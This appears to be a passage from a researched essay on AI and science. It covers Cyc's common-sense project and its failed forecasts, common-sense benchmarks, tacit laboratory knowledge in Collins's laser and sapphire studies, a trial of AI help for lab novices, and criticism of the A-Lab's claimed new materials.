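Two sentences that Lenat and Feigenbaum used as a test show how such facts support an inference: Napoleon died on St Helena, and Wellington was saddened. Any reader can tell that Wellington outlived Napoleon. In a simplified version of Cyc's notation, where a question mark indicates a blank to fill in, a program could get there as follows:

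1. It starts with two facts from the text, `(deathOf Event1 Napoleon)` and `(saddenedBy Wellington Event1)`.
2. It has a rule that anyone whom an event saddens knows about the event: `(implies (saddenedBy ?person ?event) (knowsAbout ?person ?event))`. Filling in the blanks gives `(knowsAbout Wellington Event1)`.
3. Another rule is that anyone who knows about an event was alive after it happened, which gives `(aliveAfter Wellington Event1)`.
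4. A last rule is that anyone who was alive after another person's death outlived that person, which gives `(outlived Wellington Napoleon)`.

The program doesn't need to know who the two men were, and the same rules would work for a child saddened by a hamster's death. But the first step is harder than it looks, because the text never states that Napoleon's death saddened Wellington. The rules also have exceptions. Wellington might have been sad before Napoleon died, after hearing that Napoleon was ill.

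Cyc deals with exceptions by treating most assertions as true by default. If somebody added that Wellington had died in 1820, the program would withdraw its conclusion. It also sorts assertions by context. The assertion about seeing noses belongs to a context that assumes there is enough light, and the one about not seeing hearts fails during heart surgery. At first, the team gave every assertion a number for how certain it was. Nobody knew whether a number should be 0.9998 or 0.9997, so the team dropped the numbers and had Cyc compare the arguments for and against a conclusion instead.

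General rules greatly reduce the number of facts that people have to enter by hand. By 1995, Cyc had about a thousand occupations, which make roughly half a million pairs. One assertion covers all the pairs: two occupations are probably unconnected unless one is a kind of the other. Nobody had to enter separately that surgeons are rarely masons.

Cycorp, the company Lenat founded to continue the work, later adapted Cyc for banks. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), the system flagged a possible case of insider dealing by combining an organisational chart, which showed that two people had once sat next to each other, with a rule that people who sit next to each other know each other. The rule has exceptions, such as strangers on a train, but it is reliable enough to help an investigator decide where to look.

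### A forecast in three stages

Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed a research programme for the next three decades:

1. People slowly enter a large, broad body of knowledge by hand.
2. Once the program has enough knowledge, it can learn faster by reading and by taking in databases.
3. When it has caught up with everything humanity knows, there is nobody left to learn from, so it carries out research projects of its own.

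This was a forecast that common sense would enable machines to do science. The first stage would take about ten years, 50 million dollars and 200 person-years of labour. The second would take about another ten years and produce a system with knowledge as broad and deep as a human's. On this schedule, machines would begin making discoveries around 2007.

Lenat and Feigenbaum thought this was feasible because three estimates put the number of concepts a person has at only about a million. One multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each. Another, from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, assumed that a child stores four new items an hour for 200,000 hours, which makes 800,000. That result depends on the rate of four items an hour, which is a guess. Lenat and Feigenbaum acknowledged that counting the connections between brain cells gives a much larger number, but said the way to settle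 the question was to build the system.

They did not expect knowledge to make science instantaneous. They wrote that a million people could not cure cancer in a fraction of a second, because each experiment takes months or years and its results determine which experiments are worth doing next. In 2024, Amodei gave much the same reason for expecting a century of progress to take ten years rather than one.

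Lenat and Feigenbaum also ranked their claims by how strongly they believed them. They saw overwhelming evidence that a program needs a lot of knowledge, but only a moderate basis for the three stages.

### Forty years of entering knowledge

By 1995 the team had entered about a million assertions about 100,000 concepts, which took 100 person-years of work. Lenat wrote that Cyc was approaching the point where it could learn by reading, and that he had very high hopes for the next ten years. By 2017 it had about 24.5 million assertions, and people were still adding more. In *Cyc*, a highly critical obituary of the project, Liu puts the totals at 30 million rules, 200 million dollars and 2,000 person-years over four decades.

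| | Forecast in 1987 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Entering common sense by hand | About 10 years | Still going on after nearly 40 |
| Labour | 200 person-years | About 2,000 person-years |
| Cost | $50 million | About $200 million |
| Learning mainly by reading | From the late 1990s | People still checked every assertion in 2023 |
| Making discoveries | From about 2007 | No known discoveries |

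Cyc found paying customers. At the Cleveland Clinic, it helped researchers turn questions about heart surgery patients into database searches. Lenat later said that about 95 percent of the assertions it used there had already been in the system, which is some evidence that a broad store of knowledge is useful. But to prepare Cyc for a new customer, Cycorp's staff interviewed the customer's experts and studied its documents, much as the builders of expert systems had done in the 1980s.

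### Why Cyc did not take off

Lenat often compared Cyc to a pump that needs priming, which suggests that it still had too little knowledge to start learning by itself. This is hard to believe, because in 1987 he and Feigenbaum thought that 20 to 50 percent of the million pieces of common knowledge would be enough. Cyc had a million assertions by 1995 and has grown about thirtyfold since, with no sign that learning became automatic. Some of the later assertions concerned customers' specialities, though, so its common-sense knowledge may have grown more slowly than the total.

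Secrecy is another possible explanation. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes the reception of Cyc outside Cycorp as lukewarm, possibly because it was a closed system. Davis and Marcus, who sympathise with Lenat's approach, complained in 2015 that outsiders had no way to find out what Cyc could do. Secrecy is a good explanation of why few researchers built on Cyc, but it cannot explain why Cyc failed to learn by reading, since Cycorp's own staff had full access to the system.

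Reading itself seems to have been the problem, because Cyc had to turn each sentence into exact logic, which is hard to do with ordinary writing. Lenat and Feigenbaum had noticed this difficulty in a newspaper report that an oil company had "lost" a "battle" when a court "dismantled" its protection against a "crippling" payment. They expected common sense to make such sentences manageable. It may have helped, but never enough for Cyc to work without people.

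Much everyday knowledge may also not divide neatly into statements. Early on, Cyc inferred that a bronze statue would still be a statue after it melted. It had a rule that bronze remains bronze when it melts, but no rule that a statue has to keep its shape. Adding that rule fixes the mistake, but people discover a missing rule only when the system does something absurd, and there may be no end to the missing rules.

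Language models have since acquired much of this knowledge in a way Lenat had dismissed. In 1987 he and Feigenbaum listed "If only our neural net were big enough" among the wishes of researchers hoping for an elegant shortcut. They also held that nearly all the power of an intelligent system comes from how much it knows. The success of very large networks trained on enormous amounts of text suggests that they were right about this but wrong to think that people had to type the knowledge in.

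Shortly before Lenat died, he and Marcus proposed combining language models with a system like Cyc in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023). Language models would provide fluency and breadth, and Cyc would provide reasoning that people could check step by step, with a source for each premise. To show that language models were unreliable on their own, they reported that ChatGPT had told them Romeo commits suicide at the end of *Romeo and Juliet*, and then that there was no way to know whether he dies during the play. Current models rarely make mistakes that crude.

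Mathematicians now use this kind of combination, with Claude writing proofs and Lean checking every step. But Lean starts from axioms that have no exceptions. A checker for everyday reasoning would have to rely on default rules, so it could approve the argument about the melted statue.

### The test that would impress Ernest Davis

Ernest Davis agrees with Lenat that common sense is important, but not about how close anyone was to providing it. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he named it among the main barriers to human-level AI, along with representing the meaning of language and images and the lack of a good theory of learning. He thought deep learning, the training of large neural networks, was not aimed at these problems and was unlikely to solve them without a major change of direction, and he expected the work to take decades even then. He said he would be surprised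 if AI reached human level in all areas within 50 years.

He also said he would be impressed enough to change his mind if a program could read a simple story or watch a film and answer questions about it. He would be equally impressed if one could answer all questions of the kind described in his 2016 paper on how to write science questions that are easy for people and hard for computers. One of his questions for ten-year-olds asks when a cow that died yesterday will be alive again. For older students, he recommended questions that connect textbook science to what happens in a laboratory, like his earlier example of the test tube and the beaker.

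Language models now easily answer questions about the dead cow and most stories. Researchers achieved this by continuing in the direction Davis had criticised, which counts against that part of his forecast. But his forecast covered the full range of human abilities, and answering questions about stories is only part of that. He had also said in 2019 that startling progress in understanding would shorten his timeline.

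### How the tests have fared

The best-known test of common sense uses pairs of sentences that differ by a word or two. In "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence", "they" means the police. If "feared" becomes "advocated", it means the demonstrators. The computer scientist Terry Winograd used a similar pair in the 1970s. Lenat wrote in 1995 that statistics about which words occur together do not settle such questions, but that a little knowledge about police and demonstrators makes them trivial. Hector Levesque turned such pairs into a challenge in 2011.

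At a contest in 2016, the best program got 58 percent right, not much better than guessing. By 2019 several language models, after some extra training on such sentences, scored above 90 percent, about as well as humans. Davis co-wrote a history of the challenge's defeat. Either a program can acquire the relevant knowledge by learning to predict text, or the sentences required less of it than people had thought.

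AI models also caught up with people on later tests. *Watson & Holmes* (2026) describes two of them. HellaSwag involves picking the most plausible next sentence in a paragraph, and Physical IQA has 21,000 questions about everyday actions and what objects are made of and used for. People get about 95 percent on HellaSwag. The best model scored below 50 percent when the test appeared in 2019, and GPT-4 matched people in 2023. *Watson & Holmes* also lists reasons to be careful with such comparisons: many tests are multiple choice, some answers have leaked into training data, and human scores are inconsistent across tests.

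A model that scores well on a test of common sense should also show common sense elsewhere. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked this with 23 open models of between 1 and 72 billion parameters. They gave each model four standard tests, revised versions of those tests, and eight other tasks that call for everyday knowledge, such as recognising sarcasm or an indirect request. They then checked whether the standard scores were better predictors of performance on the other tasks than a model's size and its scores in grammar, mathematics and science.

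The scores clearly and consistently helped predict performance on only two of the eight tasks. One involves predicting what people with false beliefs will do. The other, TRIP, involves tracking the physical state of things and working out what an action requires and what it leads to. The standard scores were nearly useless for predicting performance on the sarcasm task. A test of social knowledge also predicted performance on social tasks no better than a test of physical knowledge did. Gevers and Daelemans conclude that these tests are not broad evidence of common sense.

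Their result is a little more encouraging for science than for conversation, since following an experiment requires keeping track of physical states. But they used only about 100 examples of that task, and none of the models was close to the current frontier.

SimpleBench, which the YouTube channel AI Explained published in 2024, tests for a different weakness with about 200 trick questions. In one, someone keeps adding ice cubes to a hot frying pan, and the model must say how many whole cubes are in the pan a few minutes later. A model that treats this as arithmetic adds up the cubes without accounting for melting. A small group of people averaged 84 percent. The best model scored 42 percent at first and 76 percent by November 2025. Models have improved so much since then that it would be surprising if the best still scored below the human average.

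### A child's eyes and a model's library

Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for many years, uses a calculation to argue that text will never be enough. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. The optic nerves carry roughly 2 megabytes a second to the brain, so the child has received about 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data.

Llama 3's training text contains 15 trillion tokens. At about four bytes each, that is 6 × 10¹³ bytes, which a person would need more than 80,000 years to read without a break. A small child has received about twice that much data through the eyes. LeCun concludes that machines will have to learn from video or other sensory data to reach human-level intelligence.

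In the Institute for Experiential AI's *Giving AI Some Common Sense* (2024), the computer scientist Ron Brachman similarly says that young children take in a very large amount of data through their senses and by handling things, and that this data somehow turns into general principles that teachers can later build on.

One objection to LeCun's comparison is that most of what a child sees is repetition. A nursery wall looks much the same from second to second and month to month. If only 1 percent of the bytes carried anything new, the total would fall to about a fiftieth of Llama 3's text. LeCun answers that repetition is useful, because a system can only learn to predict data that has some regularity. He is right, but this means the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much anyone can learn from them.

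Experiments at Meta in 2025 support both sides. Researchers trained a model to fill in missing parts of videos, and it learned to tell possible events from impossible ones, such as an object that vanishes behind a screen. A version trained on only a week of video did better than chance. Vision therefore seems to be a good way to learn simple physics, and learning some of it seems to take far less than four years. On a harder set of videos that Meta published a few months later, people were almost perfect and the models did little better than guessing.

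Blind people's common sense is a more serious problem for the argument. Someone born blind receives none of LeCun's 10¹⁴ bytes and still knows that a pin makes a hole in a carrot. People born blind also know a lot about colour, which they can only have learned from what others say. This shows that common sense doesn't depend on vision, but it may still require a body, because blind children touch things, drop them and bump into them. LeCun could make the same argument about touch.

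The strongest evidence against Lenat comes from language models. Davis's work on science exams left open how much a machine could learn from novels and repair manuals, and language models have learned a great deal from such text. Lenat was right that people seldom state the obvious, but they constantly write things that depend on it. A novelist doesn't explain that glass breaks, but when a character drops a tumbler, somebody sweeps up the pieces. To predict the next word across enough such scenes, a model has to use the fact that glass breaks. Models cannot so easily learn from text what people don't put into words even indirectly, such as how hard to press.

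### Which failures matter for science

Plenty of scientific work can be done without common sense of this kind. The proofs of 2026 required no knowledge of how things spill or break, and a program can search DNA sequences without information about what a bacterium looks like.

Common sense matters more when something unplanned happens. Lenat and Feigenbaum give the example of a milling machine, which cuts metal parts, after someone has accidentally drilled a hole through its base plate. Most people would see at once that the machine can still take a large part, but not one small enough to fall through the hole. An expert system for scheduling the machines could not work this out, because its designers had no reason to include base plates. A current language model could probably work it out from a description of the hole, but someone would first have to notice the hole and realise it was worth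 mentioning.

Common sense can also expose errors in data. In 1995 Lenat described a prototype that used Cyc to check personnel records and could flag employees whose recorded start date was before their date of birth. Scientific data contain similar mistakes, such as a negative sample weight that results from entering the weight of the wrong container. An agent that analyses such data without noticing the mistake will produce a precise but worthless result.

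A wrong answer to the frying pan question comes from treating a new situation as a familiar one. This is probably the most worrying mistake for research, where the unfamiliar case is often the one that matters. The models that Zhang tested made a similar mistake when they applied ordinary physics to invented worlds.

Brachman adds that experts have a common sense of their own. Experienced NASA engineers, for example, would find things obvious that an outsider would never consider. A model without this knowledge may propose experiments that any specialist would immediately reject. But what seems obvious to specialists can also be wrong, as it was with the tails of cf-PICIs.

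He also thinks that common sense depends less on knowing facts than on behaving sensibly from beginning to end, which is harder to test with separate questions. Simple arithmetic supports this view. If a model makes a sensible choice 99 percent of the time at each step of a 50-step experiment, and its mistakes are independent and uncorrected, it will complete the experiment without a foolish choice about 61 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, which would match a person's score on most of these tests, it will succeed about 8 percent of the time. People get through long experiments because they notice most of their mistakes in time to correct them, an ability that multiple-choice tests don't measure.

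## Laboratory skill that written instructions leave out

Scientists often learn to use equipment by working beside someone who already can. The sociologist Harry Collins has studied how they pass on such skills since 1971. That year, he found seven British laboratories that had built or were trying to build a new kind of laser developed in Canada. *The TEA Set* (1974) reports that nobody he spoke to had built one from written sources alone, although several had tried. An AI that learns mostly by reading could face the same difficulty, depending on what those sources lacked and why.

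### A laser that nobody could build from the papers

The TEA (transversely excited atmospheric) laser produces powerful pulses of infrared light from carbon dioxide. An electric current has to pass evenly through the gas, but at ordinary air pressure it tends to collapse into an arc, so the inventors used pulses of current too short for an arc to form. The equipment cost between £500 and £2,000, and someone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days.

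The inventors worked at a Canadian defence laboratory, which kept the laser secret for two years before announcing it in 1970. The first articles served mainly to establish who had invented it first. A member of the laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". The British scientists who succeeded in building the laser had visited or telephoned people with a working one, or spent time in their laboratory. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who knew all the details but had never built the laser.

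The laboratories kept some of the missing knowledge secret because they were competing. They answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered little. Even complete openness would not have solved the problem, because the builders did not know everything that mattered. One developer had four conflicting theories of how the laser worked.

Collins and Thorne (2026), in *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, give the example of a wire in a laser. The wire connects an electrode to the capacitor that supplies the laser's current, which is about the size of a car battery. Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work. A group with a working laser kept the wire short by mounting the capacitor upside down in a frame just above the electrode.

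Length matters because a wire resists rapid changes in current, a property called inductance. The voltage it takes up is V = L × ΔI/Δt, where L is the inductance and ΔI is the change in current during the time Δt. A metre of wire has an inductance of roughly one millionth of a henry. If the current rises by 1,000 amps in a ten-millionth of a second, a metre of wire takes up about 10,000 volts, and 20 centimetres takes up about 2,000. A circuit diagram shows both wires as the same line. Visitors who copied the frame got a short wire even if nobody in either laboratory knew why it helped.

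Written information could also be too exact. One source laboratory passed on equations for the curved shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to match them almost exactly. A laboratory that tried to follow the equations could not make the electrodes. Another British laboratory shaped its own roughly with templates and a file, and an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail. Both sets of electrodes worked perfectly. Collins estimates that better cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000.

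Collins acknowledges that the TEA laser suits his argument unusually well, because the field was new and nobody had learned the relevant skills as a student. One British and one French laboratory were also exceptions to the pattern of learning by contact. They built a more advanced version of the laser at most six months after the Canadians, apparently from their own ideas. A skilled group could therefore work out for itself what written instructions left out, and perhaps a machine could too, but only by doing experiments.

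### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins later studied a case with a much longer delay in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (2000). For about twenty years, a group at Moscow State University led by Vladimir Braginsky reported that vibrations in sapphire crystals died away extremely slowly. Physicists elsewhere wanted to use sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors, but they could not reproduce the Moscow figures until 1999.

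The quality factor, Q, measures how slowly a vibration dies away. If a crystal vibrates f times a second and its movement shrinks to 37 percent of its original size in τ seconds, then Q = πfτ. These crystals vibrated about 40,000 times a second. The highest Q measured in Moscow, 400 million, means the movement took about 53 minutes to shrink that far. The highest anyone had measured elsewhere was about 50 million, which corresponds to less than seven minutes.

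Anything that touches the crystal can drain its energy and make Q look lower than it is. The Moscow group hung each crystal in a loop of thread and greased the thread to reduce friction. They had published this method and even recommended pork fat, but a group in Glasgow had been using steel piano wire and a commercial laboratory grease. The Glasgow group learned the technique from a member of the Moscow team, whom Collins calls Chekhov, when he came to work with them.

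Chekhov used fine Chinese silk, which he greased with lard or by running it behind his ear. Some of the Glasgow physicists had better skin for this than others, and their notebooks recorded whose grease they had used. Too much grease made the crystal wobble, and too little made the thread stick. Nobody could state the right amount, so they judged it from the band of grease the thread left on the crystal.

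He also hung the crystal on a much shorter thread than the Glasgow group did, which reduced the risk that the thread would vibrate in step with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in the Moscow group's book showed a short thread, but a reader could easily have taken it for a simplified drawing. Collins calls this problem mismatched salience, in which the expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to be told and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask.

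The Glasgow group thought patience was the most important thing they had learned. They used to accept a value of Q if they got it several times in a morning, whereas Chekhov would go on making tiny adjustments for days. He had time for this because he did his trial runs in a poorer vacuum, which halved the usual two and a half hours of pumping before each run.

Even with Chekhov's help, success took a year. The two groups exchanged week-long visits in the summer of 1998 without measuring a high Q. Chekhov left a piece of sapphire behind, and the Glasgow group tried twenty ways of hanging it but never measured a Q above about 20 million. He then checked his notebooks and told them that this piece was not as good as he had said. They still believed him, because they had watched him work. On his second visit, in June 1999, they measured a Q of more than 100 million, and one of them soon repeated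 the result at Stanford with no Russian present.

An agent that had read only the Moscow papers would have had to decide whether twenty failures meant its technique was poor or the result was wrong. Collins suggests that scientists could make this decision easier by publishing how many attempts an experiment took at first and how many it takes now. Machines could use this information as well as people can, and it would partly fill the gap in the record of failures that Georgescu and Narayanamurti describe.

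Personal contact was not strictly necessary here either. In July 1999 an Australian group briefly reported that it had independently reproduced the Moscow result, using tungsten wire. *A little knowledge* (2014), an editorial in *Nature*, retold the sapphire story and called the significance of tacit knowledge "moot". That seems too dismissive, since several good laboratories had failed for years to acquire the skill, but personal contact may have done no more than save time.

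### Three kinds of tacit knowledge

The laser and sapphire groups lacked several different things, and Collins later sorted them. Collins, in *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, divides tacit knowledge, which Polanyi had treated as a single thing, into three kinds:

- **Relational** tacit knowledge is knowledge that people could write down but have not, perhaps because it is secret or because they don't realise that anyone needs it.
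- **Somatic** tacit knowledge lies in the body, such as how to balance on a bicycle.
- **Collective** tacit knowledge belongs to a community, such as a shared sense of which claims deserve attention.

Most skills involve all three kinds of knowledge. Collins thinks people could in principle make relational and somatic knowledge explicit, but he sees no way at present to do this for collective knowledge. But a machine doesn't always need an explicit statement, since it can also learn from video, sensors or practice.

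Much of the knowledge the laser builders lacked was relational. A language model can learn such knowledge from text once somebody has written it down, as physicists have with the inductance of wires, but Collins and Thorne point out that new research keeps producing more of it. Video could help with the newest knowledge, because a camera in the laser laboratory would have recorded the capacitor's position even if nobody there knew that it mattered. But it would also have recorded irrelevant details, such as the colour of the bench. To learn which details matter, a machine would need recordings from many laboratories, including ones whose lasers failed, or it would have to change one thing at a time and observe the result.

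Text is least useful for somatic knowledge. Video shows a movement but not how hard the hand is pressing, so a machine would also need sensors and practice. However, the machine often doesn't have to do the job as a person would. If an instrument measured the thickness of the grease on the thread, people could write down the right amount as a number. Engineers who build laboratory robots can avoid the need for some somatic knowledge in this way, although a robot still has to learn to control its own body.

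Collective knowledge is the hardest to judge. Collins once sent several gravitational-wave physicists a paper that rejected the standard design of their detectors. A physics professor had written it competently, but the recipients decided not to follow it up. They had never heard of the journal or the author, the paper mostly cited a small circle of people, and it resembled many earlier attacks on relativity. Collins and Thorne argue that physicists learn to make such judgements mainly by talking to one another, in groups that language models cannot join.

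Their example is less convincing because several of these clues are public, and a model with a search engine can check an author's record and a journal's reputation. Knowing when to make an exception is harder. The same community considered an unlikely claim by Joe Weber, who had earned its respect. A system that goes by what most papers say would tend to dismiss new ideas, since hardly any papers support them at first.

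Models can now handle speech, and Collins and Thorne accept that one could in principle listen in on experts' conversations, but they doubt that this would be enough. Collins spent 45 years among gravitational-wave physicists and learned to discuss their work, but he lacked the general physics training they had received first. A machine might also need general training before it learned a specialty. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* (2024), Collins had already written that neural networks learn in a way much closer to human socialisation than older AI programs did.

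Collins and Thorne also argue that language models seem to get cleverer mainly because people write down more answers for them to learn from, or correct them by hand. That may explain why models stopped failing some well-known puzzles, but it cannot explain how a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, because nobody had written a disproof for it to learn from. Collins and Thorne do expect machines to contribute to research in sciences whose experts agree on methods and assumptions, such as molecular biology, where they think time and resources limit progress, not creativity. If they are right, an important part of the biology in Amodei's forecast is unusually open to contributions from machines.

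### A trial with 153 novices

Collins's cases predate language models and involve only a few laboratories. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI advice could replace a teacher at the bench. The researchers recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone.

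The participants worked for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in up to 39 four-hour sessions. They had five tasks: pipetting, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. The researchers told them the goals and taught them safety but gave them no technical instructions or help. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The assessors did not know which group a sample came from.

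The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Very few did, and the AI group did no better. The table compares the results with what people had expected.

| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' planning assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 12.0% | 27.0% |
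| Actual result | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 5.2% (4 of 77) |

With so few successes, the size of any effect is very uncertain. If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher success rate. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. Hong and colleagues calculate that a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

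The other results lean towards a modest benefit. The AI group had higher success rates in four of the five tasks, though none of the differences was statistically significant. The largest was in growing cells, where 69 percent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the figures were 80 and 62 percent, a significant difference. The AI group also finished this task about six days sooner. When the researchers split the tasks into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

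After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success at a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A small benefit from the AI models tested is therefore more likely than none, but a very large one is unlikely.

Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. This fits Collins's account of somatic knowledge, since a film can show how a person moves or what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher. The researchers had expected that to be hard, because a mentor usually teaches sterile technique and how to judge cells by eye. Video and repeated attempts can apparently replace much of an apprenticeship for someone who already has hands and eyes.

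### Wrong advice as well as missing skill

In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models and found that the AI group had trouble working out what to do. Before assembling DNA, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method, which takes no manual skill.

The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 produced the right DNA, a success rate of 21 percent, which suggested that most had failed in the lab work. But many of the 56 had also requested wrong pieces, and only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method in their last attempts. If only those 29 are counted, the success rate is 41 percent.

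The higher figure may overstate the group's manual skill, since people who chose correctly may also have been more careful at the bench. Still, Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models often gave wrong advice, so some failures came from poor answers to questions a computer could have settled. They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better.

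They therefore expect that future trials could find a larger benefit. No comparable hands-on trial with 2026 models seems to have appeared yet, and a reanalysis of old conversations can't show how much better novices would do with better advice. The original trial also can't show what trained users would gain. People who used the models more heavily were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, but a novice may not recognise a bad answer or know what to ask next, whereas an experienced biologist would often see at once that a suggestion was wrong. The benefit to experienced biologists matters more for the speed of science because they do most of the experiments.

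### Good answers and unfinished experiments

AI models do much better on written tests. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without language models on written and programming tasks, including practical questions about laboratory problems. Accuracy was about 5 percent without models and just over 17 percent with them, roughly three and a half times as high. The paper describes novices with models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. On some tests, novices using models did about as well as human experts, or better.

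This result is compatible with the trial. The novices' accuracy more than tripled, from 5 to 17 percent, but they still got about five out of six hard questions wrong. An experiment also requires many correct decisions in a row, so better advice can take people further without getting many more of them to the end, which is roughly what Hong and colleagues observed. In a written test, somebody has already noticed the problem and described it in the right terms, whereas a novice at the bench may not realise there is anything to ask about.

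Test questions that use images from scientific papers can also be tidier than laboratory work, because scientists selected those images. Everyday work includes failed experiments and ambiguous pictures. For this reason, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, from November 2026, introduces 100 routine tasks with raw data.

Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) think that only human experts can reliably choose which experiment to do next today. *LabBench* tested AI agents on this skill, using 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories. The agents received the information available at the time, and their choices were compared with what the laboratories had done. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did best, each meeting about 41 percent of the criteria. Laboratories don't always make the best choice, so some of the agents' differing choices may have been reasonable.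 But if agents really choose this badly, they will save few experiments, and r in the bottleneck formula will stay low.

The agents interpreted earlier experiments well. One-sentence hints showed that they knew enough to choose the next experiment, but they had not recognised which part of their knowledge mattered. The Glasgow physicists had the same trouble with the diagram of the short thread until Chekhov came and hung a crystal in front of them.

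## Automated laboratories and experiments that take their own time

Robots that do the pipetting make a novice's lack of manual skill irrelevant, but a person or a machine still has to choose the experiments and interpret the results. The A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California was a well-known attempt to automate all of this. It makes inorganic powders, such as oxides and phosphates, by mixing ingredients and heating them. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* reported in November 2023 that the lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 in 17 days, but critics soon concluded that none of the 41 was new.

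### How the A-Lab works

Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, the corrected version of the same paper, describe a loop of five steps:

1. **Choose a target.** A program searches the Materials Project, a database of calculated crystal structures, for compounds that should be stable but that a large database of known crystals lacks. After leaving out toxic, radioactive and very rare elements, it had 432 candidates. Of these, 146 should survive in air, and the researchers picked the ones whose ingredients were easy to get.
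2. **Propose a recipe.** A model trained on 33,343 published recipes finds known materials similar to the target and borrows their ingredients. Another model suggests a temperature.
3. **Mix and heat.** Robots weigh out the powders, mix them with ethanol and small ceramic balls, dry them and put them in a furnace.
4. **Identify the product.** A robot grinds the cooled sample and places it in an X-ray machine. The regularly spaced atoms of a crystal scatter X-rays strongly at certain angles, which produces a pattern of peaks. A neural network compares this pattern with those of known and predicted crystals, and another program adjusts a model of the crystals until its calculated pattern fits the measured one.
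5. **Revise.** If the target makes up less than half of the product, a program looks for a better route.

The last step used chemistry to improve one target, CaFe₂P₂O₉, which had formed poorly because its ingredients first turned into two other compounds that were almost as stable. Turning those compounds into the target would have released only 0.008 electronvolts per atom, too little to drive the reaction well. The program found ingredients that formed a different compound on the way, which left 0.077 electronvolts per atom for the final reaction, and the yield rose by about 70 percent.

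The program also skips any recipe that would lead to the same intermediate compounds as one that has already failed, which reduced the number of recipes to consider by up to 80 percent. In the extended bottleneck formula, this corresponds to an r of at most 5, and it applies only to choosing a recipe after someone has chosen the target.

Of the 36 compounds that the corrected paper counts as successes, 30 came from recipes based on the literature that needed no revision. But only 30 percent of the 353 recipes that the A-Lab tried produced their target.

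### Forty-one new compounds or none

The chemists Robert Palgrave of University College London and Leslie Schoop of Princeton led a detailed check of the results, published as *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024). It covered 43 compounds, the original 41 and two that people had finished by hand. The A-Lab team had classed 36 of these as full successes. Leeman and colleagues found problems with 35 of the 36, and more than one problem with some.

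| Problem | Compounds affected, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated X-ray pattern fits the measured one very badly | 18 |
| The structure used for the fit is not the one predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are in the predicted order, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the database | 3 |

The most common problem concerns atoms that can swap places. For Mg₃NiO₄, the Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel each have their own positions. Chemists have long made mixtures of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide in which the two metals are scattered at random. The A-Lab's X-ray pattern lacks the extra peak at about 21 degrees that the ordered crystal would produce.

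The size of the crystal's repeating unit also suggests a random mixture. The unit is 4.214 ångströms wide in magnesium oxide and 4.172 in nickel oxide (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre). In a random mixture, the width should shrink in proportion to the share of nickel, so a quarter nickel gives 4.214 − 0.25 × 0.042, or about 4.203, which matches the value in the A-Lab team's own structure file.

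Five other compounds were very probably lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in 1985 and 1986. These oxides are related to Naples yellow, a pigment used by the ancient Egyptians that has been lost and rediscovered several times since, "most recently by A-lab", as Leeman and colleagues put it. The programs that proposed the recipes had no record of these compounds, so making them was a rediscovery, but the team reported it as a discovery.

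An experienced chemist would have asked whether something ordinary explained the X-ray pattern equally well, such as leftover ingredients, a mixture of known compounds, or a known compound with some atoms swapped. The A-Lab looked mainly for evidence that it had made its target. Susan Latturner of Florida State University told Chemistry World (2024) that many of the A-Lab's supposedly different products had identical patterns. A specialist would have been suspicious, because identical patterns suggest one structure with small substitutions.

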